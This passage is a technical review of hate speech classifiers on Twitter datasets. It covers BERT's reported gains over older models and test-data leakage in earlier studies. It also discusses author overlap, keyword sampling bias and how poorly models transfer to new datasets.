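Papers on fine-tuned classifiers usually report the benefit of pretraining as a gain over an older classifier, with both trained and tested on tweets from the same dataset. The older classifier is mainly either logistic regression, which adds up learned weights for the words and word fragments in a tweet, or a neural network such as an LSTM, which learns mostly from the labelled tweets, with little or no pretraining. BERT usually beats both, but often by only a point or two, and its advantage on the hate class is less certain. Some of the highest scores in the field predate BERT and came from experiments in which information about the test tweets had leaked into training.

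### Gains over older classifiers

Mozafari and colleagues tested their four BERT classifiers on two collections of tweets. The first had 19,697 tweets and combined Waseem and Hovy's set with a later one that Waseem had labelled for racism and sexism. The second was the 24,783 tweets of Davidson and colleagues. They trained on 80 per cent of each collection, used 10 per cent to monitor training, tested on the remaining 10 per cent and reported weighted F1. On the Waseem tweets, plain BERT scored 0.81 and BERT with a convolutional output layer scored 0.88, compared with a previous best of 0.80. On the Davidson tweets, they scored 0.91 and 0.92, compared with a previous best of 0.90.

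Mozafari and colleagues took the earlier scores from other teams' papers and did not rerun those models on their own test tweets, so a difference of a point or two may only reflect a different split. Masud and colleagues found that random starting values alone can move scores by more than that, so plain BERT's one-point lead is hard to interpret. The convolutional version's eight-point lead is less likely to be due to chance.

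Weighted F1 also hides poor performance on hate speech. Only 142 of the 2,475 Davidson test tweets were hateful, so the hate class accounts for less than 6 per cent of the weight. Doubling its F1 from 0.4 to 0.8 would raise the overall score by only 2.3 points. The best BERT classifier labelled 63 per cent of the hateful tweets "offensive", so its recall on hate was at most 0.37, but its weighted F1 was still 0.92.

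Mozafari and colleagues argue that many of these errors are mistakes in the labels. They say annotators marked tweets as hateful because of a slur, without considering who was speaking, and that BERT had learned enough about English in general to correctly classify some of these tweets as merely offensive. Some of the misclassified tweets they print fit that description. But the score of 0.92 was calculated from the same labels, so if enough of them are wrong to excuse the errors, the score is unreliable too.

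### Gains on the hate class

The usual benchmark for the hate class is the 2017 logistic regression of Davidson and colleagues, which had a precision of 0.44, a recall of 0.61 and an F1 of about 0.51. Isaksen and Gambäck (2020), in *Using Transfer-based Language Models to Detect Hateful and Offensive Language Online*, fine-tuned BERT on the same dataset with all three classes. BERT Large, with 340 million parameters, did best, with a precision of 0.52, a recall of 0.36 and an F1 of 0.43 on the hate class. It was more precise than the logistic regression but missed far more hateful tweets, and its weighted F1 of 0.90 was no higher.

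This comparison may favour the older model, because Davidson and colleagues trained their final classifier on the entire dataset and then used it to label the same tweets. Its scores of 0.44 and 0.61 may partly reflect that overlap. Yuan and colleagues provide a fairer test, because they reran the same logistic regression ten times on held-out tweets. Its macro-F1 on the Davidson data averaged 0.758, almost the same as the 0.759 that Isaksen and Gambäck got from BERT Large on their own split. Yuan and colleagues' own network, built on pretrained ELMo vectors, reached 0.713, or 0.726 when it also trained on the Waseem data. They attribute the gap to features the network lacked, such as a sentiment score and counts of hashtags and user mentions. On the Waseem tweets, the network trained on both datasets scored slightly higher than the logistic regression, at 0.781 against 0.775.

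Zagidullina and colleagues report that BERT clearly beats the precision and recall of Davidson and colleagues' logistic regression, but they first deleted every tweet labelled "offensive", about three-quarters of the dataset. This removed the main source of error, because the logistic regression had labelled most of the hateful tweets it missed as offensive. *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* (2025) instead merges hateful and offensive tweets into one class that makes up 83 per cent of the data. A program that flags every tweet gets an F1 of 0.91 on that class. Results for "BERT on the Davidson dataset" can therefore come from three different tasks, and only the one that keeps all three classes tests whether a classifier can separate hate from offence.

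The clearest gain comes from Founta and colleagues' data, because Isaksen and Gambäck ran the older classifiers on it themselves. They could retrieve 68,299 of the 99,799 tweets whose IDs Founta's team had published, and kept 58,927 after removing spam. BERT scored an F1 of 0.39 on the hate class, compared with 0.31 for logistic regression. The gain in macro-F1 was smaller, from 0.74 to 0.76. BERT recognised 97 per cent of the normal tweets but only 30 per cent of the hateful ones, and Isaksen and Gambäck judged such scores too low for practical use.

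An attempt to improve BERT by continuing its pretraining on nearly 170,000 lines of text from other hate speech datasets reduced the standard model's F1 on hate from 0.41 to 0.29 on the Davidson tweets. One possible cause is that BERT's sentence-order task needs pairs of sentences, so some single-sentence tweets had to be cut in half.

A single F1 for the hate class also combines easy and hard cases. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) tested a BERT-based model on 946 tweets from a new collection. The model's F1 for hate was 0.48 on tweets that contained a known hate word and 0.27 on tweets without one. The 0.27 is a rough estimate, because only 15 hateful tweets lacked a hate word, and the model caught four of them. But any overall score mostly reflects the 119 hateful tweets with a hate word.

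Pretraining should help most when labels are scarce. Yuan and colleagues tested their models with as little as a tenth of the usual Waseem training set, or roughly 1,200 tweets, but these tests do not measure the benefit of pretraining. The shared network, which usually performed better, and the single-dataset version both started from the same pretrained ELMo vectors, so the difference between them reflects the value of a second hate speech dataset.

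### Why scores from different datasets cannot be ranked

Transfer learning matters more for languages with few labelled tweets. In *Hate speech detection on Twitter using transfer learning*, Ali, Farooq and colleagues (2022) compiled a list of hateful Urdu terms and used it to build a dataset of 10,526 labelled tweets. They fine-tuned several pretrained models to sort the tweets into more than two classes. BERT and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa both reached an F1 of 0.68, and DistilBERT reached 0.69. All three beat the older classifiers the team tried. The abstract does not specify how F1 was averaged, and a difference of 0.01 is too small to rank the three models.

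Members of the same group later built a set of 7,800 Urdu tweets, again using a hate lexicon, on which RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.82. This is 13 points above the score from a year earlier, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The tweets differ, the type of F1 average used for the earlier score is unspecified, and a classifier's score depends heavily on how many classes there are, how rare they are and how clearly the annotators could tell them apart.

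*Overview of Abusive and Threatening Language Detection in Urdu at FIRE 2021* (2022) describes a competition with two tasks on Urdu tweets, one for detecting abusive language and one for detecting threats. A model based on multilingual BERT won both, with an F1 of 0.880 for abuse and 0.545 for threats, although the threat task had more than twice as many training tweets (6,000 against 2,400). The language, platform and type of model were the same, so the gap of more than 30 points comes from the tasks and their data.

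In the table below, only scores within the same row can be compared, and some of those only roughly.

| Study | Tweets | Measure | Best older classifier | Best pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozafari and colleagues | Waseem, 19,697 | Weighted F1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Mozafari and colleagues | Davidson, 24,783 | Weighted F1 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Isaksen and Gambäck | Davidson, 24,783 | F1, hate class | 0.51 | 0.43 |
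| Isaksen and Gambäck | Founta, 58,927 | F1, hate class | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Davidson, 22,304 | Macro-F1 | 0.758 | 0.726 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Waseem, 15,216 | Macro-F1 | 0.775 | 0.781 |
| Ali and colleagues | Urdu, 10,526 | F1, average unspecified | Lower | 0.69 |

### Test tweets in the training data

Two neural models that predate BERT scored much higher than any in the table. Pinkesh Badjatiya and colleagues reported an F1 of 0.93 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets in 2017, and Sweta Agrawal and Amit Awekar reported 0.94 in 2018. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) set out to test these models on other datasets. They first reran the published code on the 14,949 tweets they could still retrieve and reproduced the scores almost exactly, but found that both experiments let test tweets influence training.

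Badjatiya and colleagues' model works in two stages. An LSTM network first learns a vector for each word from the labelled tweets. The researchers then keep only those vectors, average them over the words of each tweet and train a set of decision trees on the averages. They correctly trained the trees on the training tweets alone, but they had trained the LSTM on every labelled tweet, including the test tweets and their labels.

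Suppose a rare word occurs in only one tweet, which is racist and belongs to the test set. In the first stage, the network adjusts the word's vector to resemble those of other words in racist tweets. In the second stage, the trees learn from the training tweets to associate such vectors with racism, so they classify the test tweet correctly even though the word never appeared in their training tweets. This leak is more serious than having test tweets in an encoder's pretraining text, because that text has no labels.

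Agrawal and Awekar's leak came from oversampling, or copying examples of a rare class so that the classes are closer in size. They tripled the hateful tweets before splitting the data into training and test sets, so copies of the same tweet could appear in both.

The effect is easiest to see with numbers. Take 1,000 hateful and 3,000 harmless tweets and triple the hateful ones, so that there are 3,000 of each. Then put 15 per cent of the items, chosen at random, into the test set. Arango and colleagues calculate the probability that a hateful tweet has copies on both sides:

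- one copy in the test set and two in training: 3 × 0.15 × 0.85² = 0.325
- two copies in the test set and one in training: 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 = 0.057

In total, 38% of the hateful test tweets also occur in the training set. A hypothetical rule that has learned nothing about hate speech could label a test tweet hateful if it also occurs in the training set, and harmless otherwise. The rule never flags a harmless tweet, so its precision on hate is 1. With a recall of 0.38, its F1 on hate is 0.55. On the harmless class its recall is 1 and its precision about 0.62, for an F1 of 0.76. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.66.

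The rule would do far better than that, because 0.38 is a share of all 1,000 hateful tweets, most of which have no copy in the test set. Recall counts only the hateful items in the test set, about 450. About 325 of these are single copies whose two duplicates are in training, and another 115 belong to tweets with two copies in the test set and one in training. The rule therefore catches 440 of the 450, a recall of 98 per cent, and its macro-F1 is about 0.99.

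Arango and colleagues fixed both errors by training the word vectors on the training tweets only and splitting the data before oversampling. They changed nothing else in either model. The scores below are F1, averaged over ten different test sets.

| Class | Badjatiya, original | Badjatiya, corrected | Agrawal and Awekar, original | Agrawal and Awekar, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.961 | 0.881 | 0.934 | 0.883 |
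| Racist | 0.940 | 0.702 | 0.954 | 0.750 |
| Sexist | 0.893 | 0.609 | 0.946 | 0.755 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.931 | 0.731 | 0.945 | 0.796 |

Scores fell most for the hateful classes. In Agrawal and Awekar's original results, both hateful classes scored higher than the "neither" class, which has several times more examples. That pattern is unusual, and here the copying explains it.

Duplicates can end up in both the training and test data even without oversampling. Isaksen and Gambäck examined a 2018 paper that reported misclassifying only 0.035 per cent of hate speech in a mixture of the Davidson and Waseem data. They found that 74 per cent of its test data were duplicates or also appeared in the training data.

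Using BERT does not prevent these errors, so newer papers need the same checks. Yuan and colleagues, for example, oversampled the smaller classes but do not state whether they did so before or after splitting the data. Their macro-F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.78 are closer to the corrected scores above than to those inflated by leakage, which suggests that they split first.

### Two accounts with most of the hate

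Even the corrected scores depend on a further overlap, because the training and test sets contain tweets by the same people. In the version of Waseem and Hovy's dataset that Arango and colleagues retrieved, 1,590 accounts wrote all the tweets. One account wrote 96 per cent of the racist tweets, another wrote 44 per cent of the sexist ones, and together they wrote 65 per cent of the hateful tweets. A random split puts tweets from each of these two accounts in both sets, so a classifier can score well by learning to recognise who wrote them.

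Arango and colleagues estimate that a rule using only a tweet's author would reach an F1 of 87 per cent. The rule labels everything from the first account racist, everything from the second sexist and everything else neither. Of every 1,000 tweets, about 120 are racist, 200 sexist and 680 neither. If the two accounts wrote only hateful tweets, the rule correctly labels 115 of the racist tweets, 88 of the sexist ones and all 680 others. With these rounded shares, accuracy is 88 per cent, but macro-F1 is about 0.84 because the rule misses more than half of the sexist tweets. Either way, the rule beats both corrected neural models without using the text of the tweets.

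A text classifier has no access to the account name, but it can pick up an author's habits. Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this information BERT retains in *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*. They fine-tuned BERT on the 9,523 Waseem and Hovy tweets that were still available and tested it on tweets from the ten most prolific authors, where it reached a micro-F1 (here equal to accuracy) of 0.91. They then trained a simple model to predict the author from the vector that BERT's output layer uses to decide between hate and not hate. This model identified the right author 88 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the most frequent author. With BERT before fine-tuning, the figure was 84 per cent, so learning to detect hate made the authors slightly easier to identify. In the same test on Reddit comments by 25 and by 50 authors,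 fine-tuning made them slightly harder to identify.

This result shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the classifier uses it. Author and label are so closely linked in this dataset that even a perfect hate speech detector would score some authors consistently higher. Testing whether a classifier depends on known authors requires tweets by authors who are not in its training data.

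Arango and colleagues ran that test on the two neural models. They merged racism and sexism into one hateful class, split Waseem and Hovy's tweets in three different ways so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets, and averaged the results. Badjatiya and colleagues' model had a macro-F1 of 0.44 and a recall of 15 per cent on hateful tweets. Agrawal and Awekar's had a macro-F1 of 0.35 and a recall of under 4 per cent.

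These figures probably overstate the effect of unseen authors, because the splits also changed other things. In one of the three splits, most of the hateful tweets in the training set came from the three most prolific hateful accounts, so the models had little variety to learn from. In another, hateful tweets made up 27 per cent of the training set but 66 per cent of the test set.

In *You Are What You Tweet*, Chaudhry and Lease (2020) make a less drastic comparison. They used the corrected version of Badjatiya and colleagues' model, starting from pretrained word vectors, and ran ten-fold cross-validation twice, with each tenth of the data serving once as the test set. They divided the data by tweet in the first run and by author in the second.

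| Dataset | Macro-F1, split by tweet | Macro-F1, split by author |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 0.803 | 0.611 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 0.699 | 0.688 |
| Arango and colleagues' mixture of the two | 0.820 | 0.757 |

Removing author overlap between the training and test sets lowered the score by 19 points on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, and F1 on sexist tweets fell from 0.71 to 0.38. (By 2020 only six of the racist tweets were still on the platform, so this version of the dataset covers only sexism.) On the Davidson tweets the loss was only one point. The number of hateful tweets per author probably explains the difference. Chaudhry and Lease retrieved 1,118 hateful tweets from the Davidson dataset, written by 566 people, or about two each. Author overlap can therefore be a serious or a minor problem depending on the dataset, and readers need to know how the tweets are distributed among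 authors to judge which.

A classifier can reasonably use author information on purpose, since people who post hate speech often do so again and a platform knows who wrote each post. Chaudhry and Lease gave the classifier up to 20 recent tweets by each author. With a random split of Waseem and Hovy's tweets, macro-F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.88. With unseen authors, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. Even this smaller gain may be optimistic, because the recent tweets could be newer than the tweet to be classified. Chaudhry and Lease also note that suspended users can return with new accounts, and that old tweets still count against users who have reformed. They are still right that a system should use an author's history by design, not because a random split put the same authors in the training and test sets.

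### The test on HatEval

Arango and colleagues then trained both models on all their Waseem and Hovy tweets and tested them on 9,000 English tweets from HatEval, 42 per cent of them hateful. F1 on the hateful class was 0.21 for Badjatiya and colleagues' model and 0.22 for Agrawal and Awekar's. Both flagged fewer than a tenth of the tweets and missed about 87 per cent of the hateful ones.

To reduce the influence of prolific authors, Arango and colleagues limited each account to 250 tweets per class, which left 5,576 tweets, 1,490 of them hateful. They then added all the hateful tweets from the Davidson dataset, bringing the total to 7,006. After training on this mixture, the models' F1 on HatEval's hateful class rose to 0.53 and 0.62. They regard this as further evidence that the distribution of authors matters, especially since the new training set was less than half the size of the old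 one.

The table also includes two rules that do not use the tweets' text. The shares of flagged tweets and the two rules' scores follow from the published precision and recall and HatEval's class sizes.

| Training data or rule | Model | Share flagged | Precision, hate | Recall, hate | F1, hate | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Badjatiya | 8% | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
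| Waseem and Hovy | Agrawal and Awekar | 9% | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Capped mixture | Badjatiya | 60% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Capped mixture | Agrawal and Awekar | 76% | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Flag every tweet | none | 100% | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Toss a coin | none | 50% | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Most of the improvement comes from flagging more tweets. Flagging every tweet as hateful gives an F1 of 0.59 on the hateful class, which is better than one of the two improved models and close to the other. Macro-F1 rose by only four and seven points, to slightly above what random guessing would achieve. Precision fell for both models, to near the 42 per cent that flagging tweets at random would achieve.

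The cap may not account for the rest either. Arango and colleagues capped the number of tweets per author and added the Davidson tweets in the same step, so their results do not separate the two effects. Adding tweets from a second collection is itself a way of adapting a classifier to new data. The added tweets also raised the share of hateful tweets in training from 32 to 42 per cent, the same as in HatEval, which would make the models likely to flag more tweets.

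The mixture has another weakness that affects within-dataset tests. All its harmless tweets come from Waseem and Hovy, but 1,430 of its 2,920 hateful tweets come from Davidson and colleagues. A rule that only recognised which tweets came from the Davidson collection would get a macro-F1 of about 0.75, close to the 0.78 and 0.76 that Arango and colleagues' two models scored with unseen authors. Splitting by author prevents a classifier from raising its score by recognising authors, but the classifier can still raise it by telling the two collections apart, for instance by the hate-lexicon terms that Davidson and colleagues used to select tweets.

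### How much of BERT's gain survives

The two models that Arango and colleagues corrected are not BERT, so the drops in their scores don't apply directly to BERT. But the BERT experiments described above have the same weakness. Mozafari and colleagues, Isaksen and Gambäck, and *Feature Selection Empowered BERT for Detection of Hate Speech with Vocabulary Augmentation* all split their data at random within each class. Yuan and colleagues don't describe separating authors between training and test data either. In a study of privacy, Meisenbacher and colleagues drew all their test tweets from ten authors whose other tweets were in the training data.

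How much these errors inflate BERT's reported gains depends on the dataset. Splitting the Davidson tweets by author lowered the LSTM-based model's score by only about a point, so author overlap is unlikely to have distorted the comparison much. On that dataset, BERT still gains one or two points in weighted F1 over the older models, but it has no demonstrated gain in F1 on the hate class.

It is unclear whether BERT's gain on the Waseem tweets would hold for new authors. Mozafari and colleagues reported a gain of eight points, less than half of the 19 points that the LSTM-based model lost when tested on new authors. BERT might lose less, because pretraining gives it knowledge of English that does not depend on the authors in the dataset. But part of its gain may come from recognising those authors better, and the vectors that Meisenbacher and colleagues examined show that BERT can recognise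 authors. Settling this would require comparing BERT and the older models on the same unseen authors.

The gain on Founta and colleagues' tweets, from 0.31 to 0.39 on the hate class, is the best supported. Most of those tweets were sampled randomly from Twitter's public stream, so a few accounts are unlikely to dominate. But Isaksen and Gambäck found that four different users had posted the same text, a headline about the Islamic State insulting Donald Trump, which annotators had labelled hateful twice and offensive twice. Splitting the data by author could still put such copies in both the training and test sets, so a careful test also has to remove duplicate texts.

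Researchers often cannot split a dataset by author because the published data do not identify who wrote each message. When Arango and colleagues asked for this information, Davidson and colleagues supplied it, but the HatEval organisers declined, citing European data protection law and arguing that hate speech detection should focus on language and not on users. The privacy concern is reasonable, given how easily Meisenbacher and colleagues could identify authors from a classifier's internal vectors. As a compromise, Arango and colleagues suggest that dataset makers at least disclose whether a large share of the messages comes from the same people.

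## What happens when the tweets come from a different collection

Splitting a dataset by author ensures that no one's tweets appear in both halves, but both halves still come from one search. If the way the tweets were searched for links certain words to the hate label, a classifier that relies on those words will still do well on the held-out tweets. Scores usually drop on tweets that another team collected, as they did when Arango and colleagues trained two models on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and tested them on HatEval. The drop is hard to explain because a new collection usually changes the texts, the labelling rule and the proportion of hateful tweets all at once.

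### How a search turns a topic into a sign of abuse

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. In one week, 10,000 tweets contain the word "football", and 500 of them (5 per cent) are abusive. A researcher looking for sexism searches for a hashtag that people use to complain about female commentators. Fifty of the football tweets carry the hashtag, and 45 of those are abusive. The researcher adds the results of other searches and ends up with 1,000 tweets, of which 350 are abusive and only those 50 mention football.

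A classifier trained on this collection then scores the tweet "Great football on TV tonight". If the other words are equally common in abusive and harmless tweets, only "football" affects the score. Without that word, the odds of abuse are 350 to 650, or 0.54. The word occurs in 45 of the 350 abusive tweets (12.9 per cent) and 5 of the 650 harmless ones (0.77 per cent), so it is 16.7 times as common in abuse. Multiplying 0.54 by 16.7 gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of abuse of 0.9. Among all the week's tweets that mention football, the proportion that were abusive was 0.05.

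Annotators would label this tweet harmless in any collection, so the probability of a label given the text, p(y | x), has not changed, and the problem is a shift in the text. The classifier fails because it learned how likely a tweet is to be abusive when it contains one particular word, and that probability depends on how the researcher selected the tweets.

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found this pattern in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and the abusive label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

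PMI(word, abusive) = log [ p(word, abusive) / (p(word) × p(abusive)) ]

The ten highest-ranked words in Founta and colleagues' mostly random sample were all swear words, slurs or insults, while those in Waseem and Hovy's included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 randomly chosen new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70 per cent of them as abusive, although at most 5 per cent were.

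Deleting the suspect words lowered the within-dataset score. Macro-F1 was 0.805 with all words, 0.763 without the 17 search terms and 0.747 without 25 topic words that Wiegand and colleagues picked by hand. The deleted words were about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary. The true effect is probably larger, because the team looked for topic words only among the 100 most strongly correlated words. Some of these words may also reflect the habits of a few accounts, which wrote most of the hateful tweets.

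Group names can become shortcuts in the same way. In one older collection that Wiegand and colleagues examined, nearly 80 per cent of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. In a Facebook collection, Arabic first names such as Azan and Nahid correlated strongly with abuse. A classifier trained on such data may flag people for mentioning their religion or signing their name.

Large language models can also change their verdict when only the name of the targeted group changes. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four models on sentence templates in which swapping the group leaves the correct label the same. The swap reversed the verdict on 0.9 to 10.5 per cent of the hateful templates, depending on the model. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall on hateful and harmless sentences) above 0.95 on the same suite of tests, so the problem was hard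 to see from the overall score.

Slurs are better evidence of hate than "football", but they are still weak evidence. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* reports counts for a test set of 946 tweets. A word from a standard list of hate words appears in 119 of the 134 hateful tweets, but also in 518 of the 812 harmless ones. This means 19 per cent of the tweets containing such a word are hateful, compared with 14 per cent of all the tweets.

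### Focused and random sampling

Wiegand and colleagues trained the same simple classifier, fastText, on each of six datasets and tested each version on the other five. Three datasets began as random samples, to which their makers added posts more likely to be abusive. The makers of the other three used focused sampling, choosing topics or search terms likely to attract abuse. Wiegand and colleagues merged all kinds of abuse into one class, so the scores are for detecting abuse in general, not hate speech specifically. The last column shows each training set's average score on the other five datasets.

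| Training data | Source | Sampling | Abusive share | Macro-F1, within dataset | Macro-F1, mean on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | Random, boosted | 10% | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Founta | Twitter | Random, boosted | 14% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Razavi | Mixed | Random, boosted | 32% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Warner | Mixed | Focused | 14% | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | Focused | 35% | 0.81 | 0.58 |
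| Kumar | Facebook | Focused | 58% | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Classifiers trained on one random sample and tested on another averaged 0.77. The average across the focused samples was 0.58, little better than guessing. Of the three focused samples, Waseem and Hovy's had the highest score when classifiers were trained and tested on it, and the largest drop, 22 points, when they were tested on other datasets. Wiegand and colleagues take this as a sign that bias in the data produced the high score.

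They also argue that focused samples contain more implicit abuse, such as stereotypes expressed without any insult, which is harder to learn. Their evidence is that 76 per cent of the abusive posts in Founta and colleagues' data contain a word from a lexicon of abusive terms, compared with 44 per cent in Waseem and Hovy's. This measure is unreliable because the lexicon can also match many harmless posts. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, found that it matched 91 per cent of the abusive posts in a sample from Wikipedia and 77 per cent of the harmless ones.

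The comparison of the six datasets also cannot show that sampling caused the losses, because the datasets differ in platform and labelling rules. Razo and Kübler therefore drew both kinds of sample from the same source, choosing posts either at random or by searching for topic words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". They did this with two sources, 312,737 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and 1.8 million posts from the platform Civil Comments. They trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, on part of each 20,000-post sample and tested it on the rest.

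| Source | Sample | Abusive share | F1, abusive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 0.66 |
| Wikipedia | Topic words | 6.2% | 0.52 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 0.34 |
| Civil Comments | Topic words | 9.3% | 0.29 |
| Civil Comments | Posts mentioning "Trump" | 13.6% | 0.39 |

Samples built from the list of topic words were harder to classify, as Wiegand and colleagues had found. But Wikipedia and Civil Comments differed by 32 points even when both samples were random, while the sampling method changed results by 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text matters more than the sampling method. They estimate the effect of sampling at only about one point, which fits the change in overall accuracy on Civil Comments but understates the effect on the abusive class.

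Razo and Kübler's experiment doesn't test for shortcuts, though, because the training and test posts always came from the same sample, where a shortcut raises the score. They left training on one kind of sample and testing on the other for later work. Their topic searches also returned mostly harmless posts, so a word like "muslim" was less likely to become a near-certain sign of abuse than "football" was in Waseem and Hovy's data. Their results weaken the claim that focused sampling makes a dataset harder, but the 350 flagged football tweets are still evidence that it can mislead a classifier.

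### Collecting tweets without a list of hate words

A random sample avoids search terms but contains little hate. *An Information Retrieval Approach* describes a compromise called pooling, which researchers have long used to build test collections for search engines. The team took a large random sample of tweets and trained five types of classifier on each of five older datasets. A tweet went into the pool if at least one classifier scored it above a threshold. The team then drew 4,999 tweets at random from the pool and paid crowdworkers to label them.

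About 14 per cent of the tweets in this collection were hateful, compared with 5 per cent in Founta and colleagues' data. For every 100 hateful tweets with a known hate word, there were 14.6 without one, against 10.4 in Founta and colleagues' data and none in collections that keep only tweets with such words. Prolific authors are not a problem either, since only seven of about 9,500 users contributed more than two tweets.

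Pooling reduces but does not remove the dependence on keywords. The classifiers that selected tweets for the pool were trained on older datasets, most of them collected by keyword, so they may have missed hate unlike anything in those datasets. The team also simulated active learning, which needs no older datasets. A classifier starts from ten labelled tweets, selects the tweet it rates most likely to be hateful, and retrains after a person labels it. This found about 80 per cent of the hateful tweets after half of the labelling. But the simulation searched only tweets that pooling had already selected, so it is unknown how well active learning would work on the raw stream.

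BERT's weak scores on hateful tweets without a hate word, mentioned earlier, come from this collection. The team also trained BERT on it, so the scores suggest that such tweets remain hard to detect even when the training data include some. They don't measure how well classifiers transfer from keyword datasets.

### BERT on four Twitter collections

A pretrained model's score might be expected to fall less than fastText's, because the model has already learned from other text that football is a sport, not an insult. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, fine-tuned BERT on each of four Twitter datasets and tested it on all four. The datasets were those of Waseem and Hovy, Davidson and colleagues, and Founta and colleagues, plus OLID, which has 14,100 tweets that annotators marked as offensive or not. The label mapping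 again merged everything hateful, offensive or abusive into one positive class. The scores are macro-F1, and all scores in a column are for the same test tweets.

| Trained on | Positive share | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 26% | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 77% | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
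| Founta | 32% | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| OLID | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

BERT scored 18 points lower on average when it was trained on a different dataset from the test tweets than when it was trained on the same one. The losses ranged from 2 to 41 points. They averaged 27 points for dataset pairs that include Waseem and Hovy's data and 9 points for the other pairs, so a single average loss for BERT would not be very informative.

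Part of the pattern comes from overlap in the texts. Swamy and colleagues searched Founta and colleagues' tweets for the terms that OLID's makers had used and got about 6,600 hits, which may explain why BERT transfers so well between these two datasets. OLID has few tweets about race or sex. Searching it with a lexicon of racist terms gave 567 hits, and a lexicon of sexist terms gave only 55. BERT trained on OLID labelled 57 per cent of Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets as not offensive.

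Swamy and colleagues conclude that datasets with a larger share of positive examples generalise better, at least to dissimilar data. On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the best of the three BERT models trained on other datasets was the one trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets, 77 per cent of which are positive. But on OLID it did worse than the model trained on Founta and colleagues' tweets. There are only four datasets, and they differ in much more than their share of positives. Yin and Zubiaga, who reviewed several such studies, found too little consistency to say which properties make a dataset generalise.

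The merged class may also overstate how well hate speech detection transfers between datasets. In Davidson and colleagues' data, 93 per cent of the positive tweets are offensive but not hateful, so a classifier can do well in that column by recognising insults and swearing. Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023), in *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, removed the merely offensive and abusive tweets and trained five pretrained models to separate hateful tweets from normal ones. Training on the Davidson data and testing on the Founta data, or the reverse, lowered macro-F1 by roughly ten points. On the sexism part of Waseem and Hovy's data, models trained on it scored 0.86 to 0.87, while models trained on the Davidson or Founta data scored 0.51 to 0.61.

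A model can score higher on a dataset when it is trained on a different one. On HatEval's tweets about immigrants, the five models scored about 0.4 when Bourgeade and colleagues trained them on HatEval and 0.57 to 0.69 when they trained them on Founta and colleagues' tweets. One of the five had already learned from Founta and colleagues' tweets before the experiment, but the other four improved too. HatEval's official training and test sets differ in how often tweets with certain hashtags or terms are labeled hateful, so Shubeli and colleagues made their own split of the training data instead of using the official one.

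Differences in base rate cannot explain all of these losses. Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT on one of the Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain datasets and tested it on another, for all six pairings. The average ROC AUC, which does not depend on the base rate, was 0.672. At that level, a classifier ranks a harmless post above a hateful one about a third of the time, and changing the threshold cannot correct those ranking errors.

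Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) made the largest comparison of datasets and models in *How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models generalize…?* They converted the labels of nine English datasets to a common set of categories, then trained 1,698 classifiers using BERT, a smaller relative called ALBERT, fastText and support vector machines. They then trained a random forest to predict each classifier's score from features of the classifier and the data.

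Generalisation depended most on three features: the classifier had to do well within its own dataset, the training and target categories had to suit each other, and the test data could not contain too many words missing from the training data. Classifiers trained on categories such as "toxic", "abusive" and "offensive" generalised better than those trained on "hate speech". Doing well within one dataset is not enough. BERT, for example, scored 0.88 within Waseem and Hovy's data and at most 0.60 elsewhere. The random forest used to identify these features shows which ones predict a score, but they may not cause it. Datasets with unfamiliar words may also have unfamiliar labels, and the forest could then attribute part of the labels' effect to the words.

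*xList-Hate* (2026) still describes classifiers performing worse on data from a different collection. It attributes this both to shortcuts that classifiers learn from particular datasets and to differing definitions of hate.

### Unfamiliar topics and different definitions

In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) tried to study these two causes separately. They trained BERT on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which crowdworkers had labelled "toxic" or "normal". They then tested it on tweets from the datasets of Founta and colleagues and of Waseem and Hovy, and calculated accuracy separately for each original label.

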